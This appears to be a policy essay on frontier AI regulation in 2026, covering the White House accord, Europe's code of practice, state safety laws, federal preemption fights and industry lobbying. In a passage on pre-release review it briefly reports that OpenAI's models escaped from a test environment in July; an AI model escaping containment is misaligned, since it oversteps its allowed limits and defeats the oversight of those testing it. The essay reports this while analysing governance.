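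In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator under presidential control. His worry about a politicized agency is fair, but a body independent of the president can still depend on the companies that pay for it. FINRA's rules address this by giving public members more board seats than the industry has, and the planned authority could adopt the same rule on its own.

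Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. His question about who writes the rules is still a good one, because a firm that helps write a test can steer it towards what its own models already do well.

Companies can rightly reply that they know more about frontier models than anyone else and that outsiders would write worse tests without them. That is a reason to consult them, but not to let them decide. The virology test shows one way to divide the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit, developed it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists finance the fund, so industry money helped support a test whose results can reflect badly on the industry's own models.

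Another weakness of any review just before release is its timing. The AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, and a review in the last 30 days before launch would probably come too late for that kind of accident.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its six corporate signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, did not sign. The accord's four steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports.

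Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised them before. Londono (2026) was sympathetic to the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, but found that it left questions of frontier governance unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

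The accord is weakest when an auditor finds a problem. The report goes to a committee of the board, whose members answer to shareholders, and the company can still release the model. The accord also does not make different companies' audits comparable, since each company can hire its own auditor to judge its own controls. A common method would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the planned standards authority.

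Voluntary promises can still have some legal force. California's frontier safety law penalizes large developers that fail to follow their published safety frameworks, so a large developer that writes an industry standard into its framework makes that standard enforceable there. Listed companies can also face legal consequences for misleading investors about their safety practices. In both cases, though, enforcement depends on government legislation.

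### Europe's code of practice

The EU combines binding rules with a voluntary code. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code after taking comments from about a thousand participants, many of them from industry. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and prove it by other means, or risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

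Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the code's first signatories, but no leading Chinese developer was. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code might slow Europe's development of AI and expose trade secrets. On the whole, this counts in the companies' favour, because most of the firms that ask for common standards accepted one written by outsiders and backed by a regulator.

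Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. His complaint about scope is arguable, since a voluntary code can ask for more detail than the law behind it, but the one about uncertainty is harder to understand because signing was supposed to reduce it. Meta was also releasing the weights of its Llama models at the time, and developers have little control over what others do with released weights, which may have made the safety chapter less attractive. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which also provides for risk controls and outside audits but is not enforced by fines.

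Other companies asked for more time. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, urged EU leaders to pause the Act. On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, complained of unclear and overlapping rules in an open letter and asked for a two-year delay to the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission refused the next day. Although Mistral had asked for the delay, it announced a week after the letter that it would sign the code.

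The companies got about half of what they wanted. The duties on general-purpose models began on time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, a proposal that led to this year's amending law.

The missing technical standards were a real reason for that delay, but they also show a risk in making law depend on standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the main European committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. This does not prove that anyone went slowly on purpose, but the regulated industry did much of the work needed before regulation could start, and the Commission had no substitute ready when that work ran late.

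## One national law in place of state laws, and the lobbying for light rules

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators had introduced that year. In exchange, companies would voluntarily share data with the federal government. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts argued that federal law should preempt state AI laws, warning that developers might otherwise face 50 safety standards and have to report to 50 agencies.

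Companies have made much the same argument ever since. They say that complying with differing state laws is expensive, that the expense slows American developers in a race with China, and that one federal law would protect people just as well. The last claim matters most, because without it the companies have shown only that federalism is inconvenient for them, as it is for most industries.

### Three laws

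The 781 bills covered all kinds of AI, and each is binding only if it becomes law. Three states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, but only California's is in force so far. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
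| Published safety plan | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

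A large developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency, it meets all three deadlines. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, expects existing programs to need only "modest adjustments" to meet Illinois's requirements, apart from the audit.

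The details of the state laws are still easy to mix up, though a company with a legal department can cope with that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the sponsor's statement in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives 72 hours.

Illinois's law also stops local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The companies want Congress to restrict the states in the same way. The Illinois law also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Congress could therefore spare developers the Illinois duties without preempting state law, provided Illinois accepted the federal rules as equivalent.

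The first premise is therefore weak for frontier safety laws but stronger for other AI laws, most of which OpenAI would leave to the states. Colorado has a law against discrimination by AI in housing and hiring, and other states restrict how insurers use AI to decide health claims.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is about privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also draws on earlier digital technologies to argue that a patchwork is costly and self-defeating.

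The comparison with privacy law is weak because a privacy law can reach any business that keeps customer records, while the frontier laws reach very few companies. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. That is surely an undercount, since developers rarely publish their computing figures, but the true number is still small.

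Lehane warned in July that a patchwork would divert resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". The three laws exempt those companies from the safety plan and the audit. A start-up that adapts a very large open model might still qualify as a frontier developer in Illinois, because the state counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. It would then have to produce transparency and incident reports, but the heavier duties would not apply until its revenue passed $500 million.

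The main expense may be auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because accountants lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence from the developers. A company of this size can manage one audit a year, but five audits to five different standards would be an added cost of the patchwork. OpenAI has asked for common audit standards, which would address this problem.

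The premise about China is harder to test because nobody knows how much a disclosure law slows progress. Since the three laws require no approval, any delay would have to come from staff writing reports instead of doing other work. OpenAI itself has also weakened the premise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation" and that America cannot lead if people don't trust its AI enough to adopt it.

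### From SB 1047 to the moratorium

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill much tougher than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters and on auditors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle frontier risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

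Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI's March 2025 request offered voluntary data sharing instead. OpenAI could still say that it had always wanted the federal government in charge. Google also asked the administration that month to preempt state rules on frontier AI.

House Republicans soon went further than a narrow rule for frontier models by putting a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, with no federal AI law to replace them. Amodei attacked the moratorium in a newspaper op-ed, writing that states would be unable to act, with "no national policy as a backstop". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprints this passage alongside objections from the Teamsters union and others. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

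Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the White House and Congress again by August, after the vote. In November, Trump asked Congress to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Attorneys general from both parties, representing 35 states and the District of Columbia, told congressional leaders that every state should be able to protect its own residents. They were willing to discuss national standards but opposed banning state laws first, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

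The White House has since intervened in individual states, and the split over state laws doesn't follow party lines. A frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter. Fiefia later unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

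### What each proposal would preempt

Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and differences between state laws are seldom reason enough to preempt them. Bargains over preemption become likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, which is a fair description of OpenAI's position in 2026.

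| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Nothing |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Annual audits, incident reports, and federal tests that cannot block a release |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Audits, incident reports and disclosure of cybersecurity risks |
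| Anthropic, June 2026 | Only laws on tasks that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks | Outside evaluation, and a government power to block or deter unsafe models |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Few, since states could go further in most areas | Tests and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait before a new model helps build the next |

OpenAI's June blueprint was a large change from its request the year before. It offered mandatory duties in return for preemption and, under the term "reverse federalism", credited the states with writing the first draft. The Institute for Security and Technology objects to the order in which this could happen. The blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than the tests, definitions and auditors that the rest of the plan depends on. It doesn't define "severe risk", and it leaves CAISI to work out later, with the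 companies it would be measuring, how to measure self-improving AI. If Congress enacted preemption, the easy part, first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could function.

OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state laws only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", and it wants Congress to give CAISI new duties gradually. But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI can run the tests, perhaps years later. A clause delaying preemption until CAISI is ready would remove the ambiguity, but OpenAI's blueprint doesn't propose one.

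By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It also endorsed four California bills: two on outside assessors and AI auditors, one on chatbots for children and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane said OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered after a jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could affect only whether Newsom signed them. Still, Lehane had warned states in July against adding to a common core, and by September he was writing that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

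By contrast, Anthropic's June framework (2026) would let Congress preempt state laws only after passing a law at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor, and obeying the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

The framework is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a third party test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. The framework offers several versions of the agency's power to block models. In a cautious version, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to go to court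 for a remedy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved further from preemption. He treats a federal bill as primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei would also keep existing liability for harm in full.

The history of audits supports making federal law a minimum that states can exceed. CSIS recounts that drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and that legislators removed the requirement amid industry opposition. Illinois kept an audit requirement, and OpenAI now wants one in federal law. If Congress had made California's rules the national standard in 2025, no state could have tried requiring audits. Weinberg argues more generally in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures explore options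 that a single regulator never would.

Lehane's best argument for federal control is that states lack classified information and expert testers. That is true and supports federal testing, but it isn't a reason to stop states from demanding audits or faster incident reports.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders also tried to influence who was elected. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single national framework for AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

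By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to groups backing friendly candidates in state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. On these early figures, Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave. Anthropic, too, was spending to promote its own policies, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposals.

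OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign against the law's author. Brockman gave as an individual, and the company is entitled to a separate position. Even so, the campaign's attack ads may discourage other state legislators from sponsoring similar bills, despite OpenAI's endorsement.

### Two kinds of regulatory capture

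David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

Fixed costs favor large companies, so it matters who has to pay them. Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A business with a small custom model falls far below those thresholds. Sacks's objection would be a good one if Congress later lowered the thresholds, or if the duties passed down to everyone who adapts a large model.

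Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

Researchers have worried more about companies getting weak rules than about companies using strict ones against rivals. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments work on, came up in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. The experts' main fears were no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals far ahead of others. Interviews can't measure how often these tactics succeed. But CSIS finds that the toughest state bills failed and that the ones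 that passed mirror what the companies already do, which is consistent with the experts' fears.

The companies reply that the present arrangement gives them more power than regulation would. Lehane points out that frontier labs now largely set their own rules, and argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has kept advocating regulation even though this brings accusations of regulatory capture. In November he added that only a legal mandate can make every company comply. Both replies are persuasive arguments for binding law, but they don't settle who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

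### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department imposed a different kind of national rule. It used export controls, which govern the technology foreigners may receive, to bar non-citizens from Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it could not quickly check its users' citizenship, and restored them on 1 July.

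The administration that issued the order objects to "onerous" state laws, but the order imposed a far heavier burden than anything in those laws. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $26 million in 19 days, almost nine times the largest single fine in the table of state laws. Anthropic's revenue is much higher, but it could keep selling its other models.

The order was also unpredictable. It had none of the protections Anthropic had just proposed, such as a fixed list of violations and equal treatment of models with equal abilities. Lehane seemed to agree in July, when he wrote that "neither an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws" would produce a coherent system.

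Supporters of a federal statute can cite this as a reason to pass one, and they are probably right that a law with set tests and deadlines would leave less to officials' discretion. But a preemption clause restrains the states, not the Commerce Department. OpenAI's plan even asks for stronger export controls, to protect America's lead in computing power, and proposes no limit on using them against models. To give companies the certainty they ask for, Congress would have to limit the federal government's own emergency powers over AI, and it would be much harder to get a president to sign that than a preemption clause.

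### The federal bills in December 2026

The Great American AI Act, the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would preempt state laws on what a developer does before deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the three frontier laws could be among those preempted, while laws on companion chatbots would survive. The draft would also require companies to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

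OpenAI called the draft a productive step with many provisions worth supporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judges it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance as written because it preempts too much. The draft's three-year limit is a real improvement on ten years, but three years is still a long time in a field where ChatGPT is only four years old.

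In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own frontier AI framework. Londono insists that any such law is worth having only if it preempts state laws, so the dispute over preemption continues with the new proposals. On 2 December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating it on a panel covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

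Lehane urged Congress in September to act before it adjourned. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.
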